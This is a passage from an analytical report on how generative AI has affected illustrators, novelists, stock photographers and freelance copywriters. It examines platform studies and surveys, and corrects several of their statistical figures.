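Among all 332 participants, 66% considered romance authors "extremely threatened", while 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the report, explained how AI might replace novelists. A publisher that generates a novel pays no advance or royalties and can sell the book for less, and readers may choose it as they choose machine-made jumpers over hand-knitted ones. Her argument depends on readers finding the two kinds of novel similar enough, and she doubted that the outcome was inevitable.

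Even with a random sample of 258 people, the 51% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be somewhat less than half. It could be lower still if worried novelists were more likely to take part.

A survey by Adobe (2026) found much more optimism, with 84% of creative professionals feeling optimistic about their careers, although only 50% were excited about AI. Adobe sells design software and AI image tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey question was also broader, since an illustrator can be optimistic about her career because she plans to move into teaching or art direction.

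Creative workers can dislike what AI produces without expecting to lose work to it. A University of Exeter research centre found that 81% of UK designers, and 63% of writers and journalists, thought AI dulled creativity, according to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*. The question asked whether AI-generated work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences", wording that encourages agreement.

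Adobe classed 10% of its participants as sceptics who mostly avoid AI. More than half of the sceptics said AI had been bad for their work, but only 35% were pessimistic about their careers. Sceptics were more common among graphic designers than in other creative jobs, yet graphic designers were also the most frequent users among the four professions Adobe compared, with 41% using AI every day.

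## Illustration and image markets since 2022

Websites that sell or display pictures record the date of every order, sale and upload, so researchers can test fears about illustration by comparing activity before and after image generators appeared. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, dates their arrival to the summer of 2022. Midjourney opened to the public on 12 July, OpenAI began inviting a million people to use DALL-E 2 on 20 July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August.

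NovelAI, an American subscription service, then trained a version of Stable Diffusion on pictures in the style of Japanese animation (anime) and launched it on 3 October 2022 for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it for free. Two research teams have used these events to measure how cheap AI-generated pictures affect the people who draw such pictures, and their results seem to conflict.

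### Commissioned drawings in China

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission pictures. A customer posts a description and a budget, then picks one of the artists who apply. China had no image generator of its own at the time, and policy, language and payment barriers kept people there from using foreign ones, so a leaked image model changed the market suddenly.

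The model could only draw in an anime style. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare orders for *tachie*, full-length standing drawings of a character, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to produce well. They collected 197,068 orders from across the site, dated January 2022 to February 2023. They report that, relative to wallpapers, the average price of character drawings fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

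These percentages can't all be right. Suppose customers ordered 100 drawings at 100 yuan each, for a total of 10,000 yuan. If the price then fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%, they would buy 221 drawings at 36 yuan each and spend 7,956 yuan, about 20% less.

The discrepancy comes from the way the researchers turned their estimates into percentages. They estimated changes in the natural logarithms of price, orders and revenue. Revenue is price times orders, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the first two estimates should add up to the third, and they do (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567). But the researchers then multiplied the estimates by 100 and reported the results as percentages, which is approximately right only for small changes (0.05 means a rise of 5.1%). The exact change is e raised to the power of the estimate, minus one, where e is about 2.718.

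| Character drawings relative to wallpapers | Estimate | Percentage in the paper | Exact percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

With the exact figures, the customers in the example order 335 drawings at about 53 yuan each and spend about 17,600 yuan. Revenue therefore rose by about three quarters, more than the paper reports. This resembles the hypothetical case in which the price of a picture halves, orders triple and AI complements illustrators.

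The researchers calculated revenue from the lower end of the price range that customers posted, such as 50 yuan for a range of 50 to 200. Their main figures cover all orders, although artists completed only about a third of them, so revenue here differs somewhat from what artists earned. For completed orders alone, the estimates imply that prices fell by 39% and revenue roughly doubled, so the main result still holds.

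The comparison is weaker because it covers only one category that the leak affected and one that it didn't. The paper describes every effect as significant at the 1% level, but anything else that made character drawings more popular that autumn, such as a hit game, would look like an effect of AI.

Zhang and colleagues also had no record of the artists' hours or tools. If artists used the leaked model to work twice as fast, they earned about as much per hour as before. If they kept drawing by hand, and the new orders took as long as the old ones, they worked more than three times as many hours to earn 76% more.

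Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders completed after it, so newcomers with image generators took little of the market. However, the data cover only the first few months, when newcomers had had little time to build a reputation.

Most of the growth came from people who wanted a picture for their own use. The estimates imply that these personal orders rose about nineteenfold while their average price fell by 63%. Growth that fast must have started from a small base, and something else may have contributed, such as a change in how customers labelled their orders. Commercial orders, which give the buyer the right to use the picture in business, changed much less, with their price falling by about 9% and their number rising by about 48%.

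### Stock images

Stock image sites license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest. Buyers there pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and every picture costs the same. If a buyer pays $30 a month for ten pictures, the maker of each one receives $1.

In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It excluded AI-generated pictures of real brands because the site feared copyright trouble. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks.

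Goldberg and Lam's headline result is that total sales under the ordinary terms rose by 39% relative to the brand names. This, too, is a logarithm read as a percentage, and converting it gives about 48%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each sale took place in the month of upload, which they made because they could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the increase shrank to about 13%.

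Sales of pictures made without AI fell by about a third under either assumption. The loss to sellers who didn't use AI is therefore better established than the growth of the market.

About 24 of every 100 new pictures under the ordinary search terms used to sell. For pictures made without AI, the share fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to the brand names, which would leave about 18. A seller earning $1 per sale would make about $18 from 100 pictures instead of $24. Sellers can't win buyers back by charging less, because the site sets the price.

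The paper also reports about 23% fewer sellers of non-AI pictures, although the total number of sellers rose by 88%. Goldberg and Lam counted everyone who added at least one non-AI picture under a given search term in a given month. Nobody knows how many of the lost sellers left the business, because the count also leaves out photographers who switched to AI and those who, for example, stopped adding pictures of tennis balls but still photograph dogs.

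Some sellers withdrew before they faced much competition. In the six months after the announcement, when AI pictures were still scarce, uploads of non-AI pictures fell by about 14%.

Sellers who worked without AI cut back less on pictures of people than on other subjects. The site requires a release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is hard to supply for a generated face that happens to resemble someone. Uploads of non-AI pictures eventually fell by 17% under search terms that mostly return pictures of people and by 23% under other terms. But sales of non-AI pictures fell by just over 30% in both groups, and the share of new non-AI pictures that sold fell further for people (6.8 percentage points) than for other subjects (4.0).

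Goldberg and Lam warn that niche subjects are particularly at risk, because total uploads grew fastest there after the site began accepting AI images. But uploads of non-AI images fell by only 13% under the smaller search terms, compared with 25% under the larger, more popular ones.

### Pictures on Pixiv and DeviantArt

Anyone can look at illustrations on Pixiv for free. Artists post there partly for pleasure and partly in the hope of selling monthly subscriptions, commissioned drawings or books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by Sueyoul Kim, Ginger Zhe Jin and Eungik Lee, examines what happened on the site when NovelAI launched its image generator.

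The researchers compared illustrators with comic artists. A comic needs the same character, with the same hair and clothes, in every panel, and NovelAI's pictures varied too much for that. In November 2022, AI produced about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

Between October 2022 and March 2023, illustrators who had been on Pixiv before the launch uploaded 10.1% fewer pictures relative to comic artists. The average illustrator had been posting about one and a half pictures a month, so the difference is roughly two pictures a year. The most prolific 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that image generators helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they could not observe whether artists used them this way.

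The gap was wider among artists who sell their work. Commercial illustrators, whose posts mostly carried links to shops or subscription pages, uploaded 14.3% less relative to commercial comic artists. Part of that gap arose because commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to non-commercial ones, so commercial illustrators did not necessarily post 14.3% less than before.

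Each illustration also received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. The drop was largest for fan art of the games and series that attracted the most AI pictures. Uploads also fell more for those subjects, but that link is weaker and could be due to chance. The most exposed illustrators responded by drawing characters from a wider range of series and by avoiding tags that were common on AI pictures.

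Illustrators who joined the site after the launch posted about 90% of the AI-generated work, and those who relied on AI each uploaded about 15 pictures a month. Fewer than 0.5% of the illustrators already on the site switched mainly to AI.

DeviantArt, another site for sharing art, introduced an image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. It included every artwork on the site in DreamUp's training data unless the artist opted out. Artists protested, and the company announced a change to the default two days later.

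Lin followed 4,388 digital artists and 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls, from 2021 to 2023. None of them posted AI work. All had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured art before 2021, so they were probably more accomplished than most users. After DreamUp's launch, the digital artists' output fell by 21% relative to the craft artists', or three to four fewer artworks a year. That estimate comes from a method designed for counts, while an ordinary regression gives a fall of 12%, which could be due to chance.

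Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. They posted about 24% less on DeviantArt, but their posting on Instagram hardly changed. Apparently they were making as much art as before but keeping some of it off DeviantArt because they no longer trusted the site.

### Why the results differ

Revenue rose on Mihuashi, while illustrators posted less on Pixiv, although both studies concern the same model in the same month. Several differences between the sites help to explain this.

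| Site | Price of a picture | Main audience | Artists who use AI | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mihuashi | Depends on the customer's budget | Private customers, some companies | Included | Orders and their value |
| Stock image site | The same for every picture | Businesses and media | Included in totals, excluded from non-AI figures | Uploads and sales |
| Pixiv | Free to view | Fans | Included, but very few | Uploads and bookmarks |
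| DeviantArt | Mostly free to view | Fans, some customers | Excluded from the 21% | Uploads |

The Mihuashi figures cover every artist, including any who had begun to use the leaked model without saying so. If AI helped artists take on cheap orders, the figures include the extra income. Lin's estimate of a 21% fall on DeviantArt, by contrast, excludes artists who posted AI work, so it does not describe digital artists as a whole. About 11% of the artists in Lin's wider sample posted AI work, and those of them already on the site published 55% to 60% more after DreamUp arrived.

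Lower prices can bring in new customers. Someone who would never have paid 600 yuan for a drawing of a favourite character might pay 200, and Mihuashi let customers name a budget. Prices on the stock site could not fall, so sellers with lower costs uploaded more pictures instead, and each picture became less likely to sell.

The type of buyer also matters. Most of the new orders on Mihuashi came from private customers, who may buy more pictures when prices fall. A publisher with 20 books needs only 20 covers, even if covers get cheaper. Illustrators who depend on publishers, magazines and advertisers will therefore probably see less of the growth that Mihuashi's artists had. On the stock site, which serves businesses and the media, buyers did switch from human work to AI pictures. Postings for design work on freelance platforms have also fallen.

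Uploads are a poor measure of income. Artists who boycott a site post less there without losing commissions, and artists who have lost clients may post more to find new ones. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* attributes a fall in activity on LOFTER, another art-sharing site, more to what artists inferred from its AI policy about the site's commitment to them than to the AI tool itself. Lin also cites a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose, which found that LOFTER's artists published 40% to 50% less after the site introduced an image generator, and that their output did not recover when the site removed it.

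Professional photographers in Britain who answered a survey of Association of Photographers members had 46% fewer pictures on public view on their websites but reported 10% more income than a year earlier, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). They probably showed fewer pictures because they feared that AI companies would copy them.

Protest is a less convincing explanation for the drop in bookmarks on Pixiv, because NovelAI was another company's product and the drop came from viewers rather than artists. The Pixiv study is therefore better evidence of competition than the DeviantArt study. But bookmarks aren't payments either, and only 2.3% of the illustrators already on Pixiv counted as commercial.

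This evidence is old by the standards of image generators. The Mihuashi data end in February 2023, the Pixiv data in March 2023 and the DeviantArt data in December 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggested that commercial orders changed less than personal ones because the models of the time could not match the detail of professional designs, and because copyright problems might limit business use. They also thought established artists kept nearly all the orders because the models could not make the small corrections customers ask for. In March 2025, OpenAI released a feature that could redraw an existing picture in a chosen style, and about a million people signed up within an hour. Commercial clients now have much better tools than they had in any of these studies, so the early results probably understate how many can do without an illustrator.

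### What illustrators report about work and pay

None of these studies measures an illustrator's total earnings from all clients. The main source for that is surveys, mostly run by organisations that represent creative workers.

Some illustrators reported losing work early on. In May 2023, nearly 27,000 Japanese creators, including illustrators, photographers and writers, answered an online survey about AI. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 58.5% worried about losing their jobs. A few had already lost contracts, including one whose client said that AI could generate pictures instantly. In Britain, about a quarter of the illustrators who answered a Society of Authors survey in early 2024 said they had already lost work to generative AI.

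In October 2025, the Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 responses to a survey much larger than the Society of Authors'. Illustrators made up 54.2% of the participants and manga artists another 15%, according to Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. About 12% said AI had reduced their income over the past year. According to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 9.3% had lost between a tenth and half of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half.

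While 12% of respondents reported lower income, 88.6% considered AI a threat to their livelihood. Those who had lost income said clients wanted work sooner and for less money, often with AI tools, and that some had stopped ordering.

A newer Japanese survey found that a higher share of respondents had lost income. In March and April 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators, such as illustrators and designers. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% had earned less over the past year because of AI, 9% had earned more and 49% had seen no change. Of those who earned less, a fifth (roughly 13 people) had lost at least half of their sales.

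The two organisations questioned different groups, and Nikkei's sample of 300 was about an eightieth the size of the other, so the figures of 12% and 22% do not show that losses nearly doubled in six months. Even if Nikkei's sample had been random, the true share could easily have been 17% or 27%.

The Nikkei survey is more useful on causes. Among people whose income had fallen, 40% said that clients had replaced their work with AI, and 24% blamed competitors who used it. One illustrator said companies were using AI for generic icons and simple designs. The survey also found that 24% had clients who required them to show that they had not used AI, which suggests some new demand for human work.

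A person can lose work to AI and still earn more overall. PetaPixel reports that 58% of the British photographers surveyed had lost work to generative AI, yet the respondents' income rose by 10%. They may have found other clients or raised their fees, or a few high earners may have pulled up the average.

The *State of Illustration 2025* report, by Darren Di Lieto, found that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain and falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist (2025). Di Lieto thought that children's publishing still looked strong. Part-timers may be losing the small jobs that clients can most easily do themselves with AI, which would fit the Nikkei illustrator's account, but part-timers also have less steady work in general.

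### Who answers the surveys

Surveys like these are voluntary, and people who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer them. Suppose 500 of a country's 10,000 illustrators, or 5%, have lost income because of AI. If half of those 500 respond but only a fifth of the other 9,500 do, the survey will get 250 responses from people with losses and 1,900 from people without. Nearly 12% of respondents will have lost income, more than double the true share.

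A bigger sample doesn't correct for self-selection. With almost 25,000 responses, the Freelance League's 12% figure has very little random error, but it still describes only the people who chose to respond.

About 600 of the photographers' association's estimated 3,000 members responded to the survey, and 58% of them (348 people) said they had lost work to AI. If none of the other 2,400 had, the share of all members would be about 12%, and if all of them had, it would be about 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

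Many of the organisations involved also campaign on AI. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a report by the Association of Illustrators and four other creators' organisations, which uses evidence from more than 10,000 creators to call for urgent government action. In its invitation to another survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators tells illustrators that the results will support campaigning and talks with the government. It also asks people whom AI has not affected to respond, but illustrators who are angry about AI are more likely to complete the survey and to pass it on to friends who feel the same.

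Surveys can also be biased in the opposite direction, because they miss people who have already left the trade. In the Nikkei survey, 6% of participants had decided to stop creative work or were considering closing their business, and the next survey may not reach them.

Even an honest and representative participant may not know why her income fell, because clients rarely explain why they stop commissioning work. The illustrator Nadia Flower, who took up part-time work after more than 15 years of full-time freelancing, told Creative Boom that she had done only one live event and one other commission all year. She blamed the "global economy, AI, and algorithms that don't work for small creatives".

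Fees were already under pressure before generative models. An illustrator interviewed for Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* recalled that book or magazine covers paid about £450 fifteen years earlier, and said some offers were now £350, a fall of about 22% before inflation. Image generators existed for only the last few of those years. Another illustrator, Willa Gebbie, mentioned smaller budgets, agencies that had lost contracts and publications that had closed.

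The surveys are most believable where their results agree despite these problems. In Britain, the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings* reports that freelancers and self-employed workers have felt AI's effects most, and that creative workers expect worse effects in future than they have experienced. The Japanese surveys show the same gap between fear and experience. A minority of illustrators have lost income to AI, and a smaller minority have lost most of their income, but the exact shares are unknown.

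### An illustrator in Malaysia

AI can replace the drawing in an illustrator's job as well as take away commissions. Azmi (2026), in *Hired to draw, told to prompt*, describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian who took a job as an illustrator with a textbook publisher after graduating in graphic design in 2025. Her employer had her type instructions into an image generator instead of drawing. "I was hired as an illustrator, but I ended up becoming a prompt editor," she told The Straits Times.

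Most of the evidence on illustration would not capture her case. A survey about lost income would record no loss because she had a salary, and a headcount would show no decline because the publisher had filled a job for an illustrator. But the publisher had stopped paying her to draw, and any freelancers who used to illustrate its textbooks may also have lost work.

Azmi also cites Malaysian government data that recorded 1,087 cases of job loss for every 1,000 workers in the creative sector between 2022 and 2025, the highest rate among the occupations compared. The figure exceeds 1,000 because it counts some people more than once. It also combines creative workers with people in advertising, marketing and public relations, and includes jobs lost for any reason, so it can't show how many illustrators lost their jobs to AI.

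## Copywriting and freelance writing since ChatGPT

Freelance writers could lose commissions to AI in much the same way as illustrators. Three research teams have used records from freelance platforms to measure how work changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. All three found less work for writers, but their headline figures range from 2% to about 50%, partly because the teams counted different things.

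### Contracts and earnings on Upwork

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less, such as data entry. The average freelancer started a job every two to three months and earned about $200 a month on the platform, so few of them can have lived on their Upwork earnings alone.

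The paper reports that after ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the other freelancers. But its more detailed results imply a much larger fall in jobs. Writers became about 10% less likely to start any job in a given month, and those who did start one took on 4.7% fewer jobs. Suppose 100 writers normally find work in a month and start two jobs each, for a total of 200. If only 90 find work and they average 1.9 jobs each, the total is 171, a fall of about 14%.

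The 2% is probably so low because of how the researchers handled months without work. Zero has no logarithm, so they used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar function that is defined at zero. When most values are zero, as they were here, a change in that function no longer approximates a percentage change. The 5.2% fall in earnings has the same problem.

Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for freelancers who offered design, image editing and art, starting from the announcement of DALL-E 2 in April 2022. They report 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings. These results are almost the same as those for writers, and the same doubt applies to them.

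A good reputation did not protect freelancers. The researchers compared people by past jobs, past income, client ratings, hourly rate and whether they had Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. No measure showed stronger freelancers clearly losing less, and some showed them losing more, although many of the differences could be due to chance. The paper calls this "suggestive evidence" that AI hurt top freelancers disproportionately. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by the same authors for a general audience, says more firmly that high-skill freelancers were hit harder.

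One possible reason is that AI helped weaker freelancers produce work almost as good as that of the best, who still charged more. Hui and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on who used AI or what clients had asked for. They also collected the profiles in April 2023, so their data leave out anyone who had closed an account by then. If writers who had lost all their work were more likely to leave, the true losses were larger than the study estimated.

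### Job posts for writing and design

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts instead of contracts. Posts are a more direct measure of what clients want, but only about a quarter of those on the platform they studied, which they do not name, led to a hire. According to the more detailed 2024 working paper, they used 1.2 million fixed-price posts from 61 countries, dated July 2021 to July 2023.

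The study compared writing jobs with data entry, audio services and video services, which it classed as manual-intensive. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing posts had fallen by 30% relative to these jobs, software and web development posts by 21%, and engineering posts by 10%. Other statistical methods put the fall in writing between 21% and 32%. Data entry is an odd choice for the comparison, since a chatbot can do some of it. If AI reduced those posts too, the estimate for writing is too low.

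The researchers also report that job posts for image work fell by 17% relative to manual jobs after image generators arrived in July 2022, with falls of about 18% in graphic design and 16% in 3D modelling. Part of that period came after ChatGPT's release, but the fall up to November 2022 was still about 13%.

The design result is less secure than the one for writing. The main estimate appears to give every country equal weight, regardless of how many jobs its clients posted. The working paper by Demirci and colleagues also lists each category's share of all posts, which allows a rough check without that weighting. From the year before the image generators were released to the year after, graphic design rose from 22.2% of posts to 24.3%, and the three manual categories together rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Both shares grew by about a tenth, so design posts roughly kept pace with manual ones across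 the platform. The same check for writing gives a relative fall of 29%, close to the published figure.

Among clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets for writing, software and engineering jobs rose by about 6% relative to manual jobs, and each post drew about 9% more bids. Xinrong Zhu, who co-wrote the study, said in an article for Imperial College London that AI had probably taken the simpler, shorter jobs, leaving the harder and better-paid ones.

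Average pay per job can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a client posts four product descriptions at $50 each and one report at $300, an average of $100 per job. If the client uses ChatGPT for the descriptions instead, the average rises to $300, but the client's spending on freelancers falls from $500 to $300.

### Which kinds of writing declined

"Writing" covers everything from product blurbs to novels. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided it more finely by sorting more than three million posts on a large, unnamed platform into 116 groups, based on the skills clients asked for. They labelled the groups with help from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They classed 12 as substitutable, meaning that someone without expertise could do the job with a chatbot; 59 as complementary, meaning that a chatbot would speed up the work but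 an expert would still be needed; and 45 as unaffected.

By August 2023, posts in the substitutable groups had fallen by 24% relative to the unaffected groups, where posts had risen by 17% as the platform grew. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and concludes that substitutable posts fell by 7%, but the two percentages have different bases. If each kind of work started with 100 posts, unaffected work rose to 117 and substitutable work fell to 89, which is 24% less than 117. The actual fall was therefore about 11%, and more than half of the 28-post gap was growth that writers and translators missed out on.

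| Kind of work | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Real estate writing | −52% |
| Translation between Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content, the largest affected group | −20% |
| Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos | No significant fall |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

The researchers advise caution with the figures for individual groups, some of which were already changing before ChatGPT. Still, the order of the groups is plausible, since "about us" pages are short and much alike, while a video script has to fit the pictures. In the substitutable groups, the decline was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less.

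Applicants per substitutable job rose by about 22%, mainly because roughly the same number of people applied for fewer jobs. The researchers conclude that budgets did not change. Their best estimate is a fall of about 12%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Like Hui and colleagues, Teutloff and colleagues found little sign that experience protected writers. Posts in the substitutable groups fell about as much for novices as for experienced freelancers. In the complementary groups, however, posts for novices fell by about 15%, but posts for more experienced people hardly changed. Clients may have kept the beginner-level work in these groups for their own staff, who could now use a chatbot.

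| Study | What it counts | Time after ChatGPT | Change for writers, relative to other freelancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings of active freelancers | 5 months | Reported as 2% fewer jobs, but probably about 14% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | 8 months | 30% fewer posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | 9 months | 24% fewer posts, including translation |

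These three studies measure the effect of models from 2022 and 2023, when many clients had only just heard of ChatGPT. A client who found its blog posts too bland in 2023 might accept posts written by a 2026 model. The studies cannot show how much further the decline went after that early period.

### The end of the pandemic boom

Freelance job posts might have fallen even without ChatGPT. Companies moved a lot of work online in 2020 and 2021, and they may have needed fewer freelancers once offices reopened and interest rates rose.

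A general slump in freelance work could explain some of the decline in writing posts. In Demirci and colleagues' data, writing posts in the average country fell by about 39% after ChatGPT's release, while posts in the three manual categories fell by about 12%. A slump that affected all categories equally could therefore account for about 12 of every 39 writing posts lost, but not the other 27.

A general slump is an even weaker explanation for the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, because total demand there was growing. Both teams also checked whether the gap between writing and other work was already widening before ChatGPT. Teutloff and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on 30 May 2022, leaving out all data from after the real release, and found no effect. That test should have detected a boom that had been fading since early 2022.

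The objection is harder to dismiss if the boom was in the businesses that buy copy. People write "about us" pages when they set up websites, and real estate copy when they sell houses. US home sales fell steeply as mortgage rates rose in 2022 and 2023, which may explain part of the 52% drop in real estate writing. Demirci and colleagues left out search engine optimisation and social media marketing, two of the fields closest to commercial copywriting, from their main analysis because demand for them was already moving differently before ChatGPT. Adding them back did not change the estimates much.

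None of the three teams used data from before 2021, so they cannot show whether writing job posts fell below their pre-pandemic level. They show that writing declined relative to other freelance work soon after ChatGPT appeared. If the end of the pandemic boom were the only cause, that relative decline should have stopped within a year or two.

### Upwork and ChatGPT up to 2026

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which researchers at OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients ask for on Upwork. Its data on job posts run to June 2026.

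All six authors work for either OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, or Upwork, which makes money when clients hire people. Both companies gain if readers believe that AI creates work for freelancers as well as taking it away. Outsiders cannot check the figures without the companies' data. The findings on writing are more believable because they do not help Upwork's case.

Content writing, which includes blog posts, articles and scripts, accounted for 14.5% of a sample of about 36,900 ChatGPT conversations between January 2025 and June 2026. It accounted for only 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. The gap does not measure lost jobs, because the sample includes personal conversations, such as requests for a bedtime story, that would not otherwise have led someone to hire a writer.

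The trend in job posts is better evidence. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall, though the paper gives neither rate. Over the following year, content writing's share of posts fell from about 1.8% to 1.3%.

The authors put content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 at about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If the ChatGPT share was already near 14.5% in early 2025, content writing made up almost 5% of Upwork posts in early 2023 and has since lost roughly three quarters of that share.

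Visual work has held its share of posts better. Graphic, editorial and presentation design made up about 10.5% of posts in the first half of both 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, art and illustration slipped from 1.24% to 1.10%, and video and animation grew from 8.6% to 10%. The total number of posts may also have changed, so these shares do not show whether designers had more or less work.

The paper then tests whether freelancers are losing the kinds of work that people do most with ChatGPT. For each of 63 categories, it divides the category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A high ratio means that people use ChatGPT for that work a lot relative to how often clients used to hire someone for it. In 43 categories the result fits substitution, meaning that either the ratio was high and the category lost share on Upwork, or the ratio was low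 and the category gained share.

The other 20 do not fit this pattern. Six gained share even though people often use ChatGPT for them, so AI may complement that work. Fourteen lost share even though people seldom use ChatGPT for them, which suggests the declines had other causes.

The 14 are weaker evidence against substitution than they seem, because the sample covers only ordinary consumer ChatGPT accounts. It excludes companies that replace a freelancer with another firm's model or with an AI tool built for programmers. Web development had the largest recent loss of any category, nearly two percentage points in a year, but made up less than half a percent of the conversations.

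The higher budgets for AI-related freelance work seem to reflect bigger projects rather than better-paid time. Posts count as AI-related if clients want AI skills, require AI tools or need someone to improve a model's output. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for these posts than for others in the same category and month. Clients who paid by the hour offered only about 1.5% more for such work, but the people they hired worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

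It is also unclear how many writers can get this work. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the most common task in AI-related posts, and the share involving AI-generated written content fell between 2023 and 2025.

The authors acknowledge that their two datasets are not directly matched, that neither represents the whole labour market, and that their comparisons do not show cause and effect.

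### What copywriters say happened

Copywriters sometimes know why a client or employer stopped needing them. In December 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant published *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, part of his series *AI Killed My Job*. In it, 12 professional copywriters describe shrinking departments, lost jobs, clients who stopped ordering and businesses that had to close. Some feared losing their apartments, and one had turned to sex work.

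The article's full title begins with a quotation from one of the copywriters: "I was forced to use AI until the day I was laid off." Simon Willison (2025) quoted another on his technology blog. This copywriter had once hoped to provide jobs for other people, but now felt like "someone who edits AI" and was struggling with a loss of self-worth.

Stories like these cover staff copywriters and others whom the platform studies leave out. They also record events that counts of job posts miss, such as an employer making a writer use AI and then dismissing her. They describe working conditions in 2025, two years after the data in the three academic studies end.

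Merchant's accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, because he was collecting stories from people who had lost work to AI. He could have found 12 copywriters who had lost their jobs whether the overall share was 1% or 50%. He is also a committed critic of AI. According to the page for the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites and sees AI as a tool that bosses use to weaken workers. His views probably affected which accounts he chose, though that does not make the accounts untrue.

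Even a truthful account of losing work can leave the cause uncertain. Disassociated's *Copywriters who lost work to AI tell their stories* (2025) quotes a writer who had produced corporate content for about ten years. In spring 2023, a small marketing startup laid this writer off after about six months, along with most of its staff. The startup may have lost clients to AI, but small startups often fail, and the layoffs came only a few months after ChatGPT was released.

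### Editing AI drafts

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that fixing clients' AI-generated drafts is becoming a common kind of freelance work. In interviews for a study still in progress, freelancers reported that some clients try AI first, notice that the text sounds machine-written, and hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for original writing.

Translators went through the same change before ChatGPT. As machine translation improved, agencies began sending them machine drafts to correct, which is called post-editing, and paid less for this than for a new translation. Correcting a draft that reads well but contains mistakes can take more care than translating from scratch, because the translator has to check every sentence against the original.

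Suppose a copywriter used to charge $200 for an article that took four hours, or $50 an hour. A client now offers her $80 to edit an AI draft. If the editing takes one hour, she earns $80 an hour but needs other work to fill the remaining three. If she has to check every fact and rewrite half the text, the job takes three hours and she earns about $27 an hour. Clients tend to set the fee as if the draft needed only light editing.

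Rajpal expects writers who only correct AI drafts to get less practice at writing. He also expects better models to need fewer corrections, so the editing work may disappear as well. His paper is an argument with little data of its own, and he gives no figures for how many writers now edit AI drafts or how their incomes have changed. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in posts for editing during 2023, which fits his view that editing work lasts at first but is too early to test whether it later disappears.

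### Moving to other work

Freelancers can also move away from the tasks that AI does well. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* cites research by Yiu and colleagues, who found that freelancers in fields more exposed to AI began bidding on higher-value contracts and on work outside their old field. Their existing skills limited how far they could move. A blog writer can probably learn to run a company's newsletter, but few can compete for chatbot jobs, which nearly tripled in number.

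New freelancers may be adapting to generative AI by avoiding text and coding work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancing in Kenya, describes an earlier study of Upwork in which fewer newcomers entered these fields after generative AI arrived.

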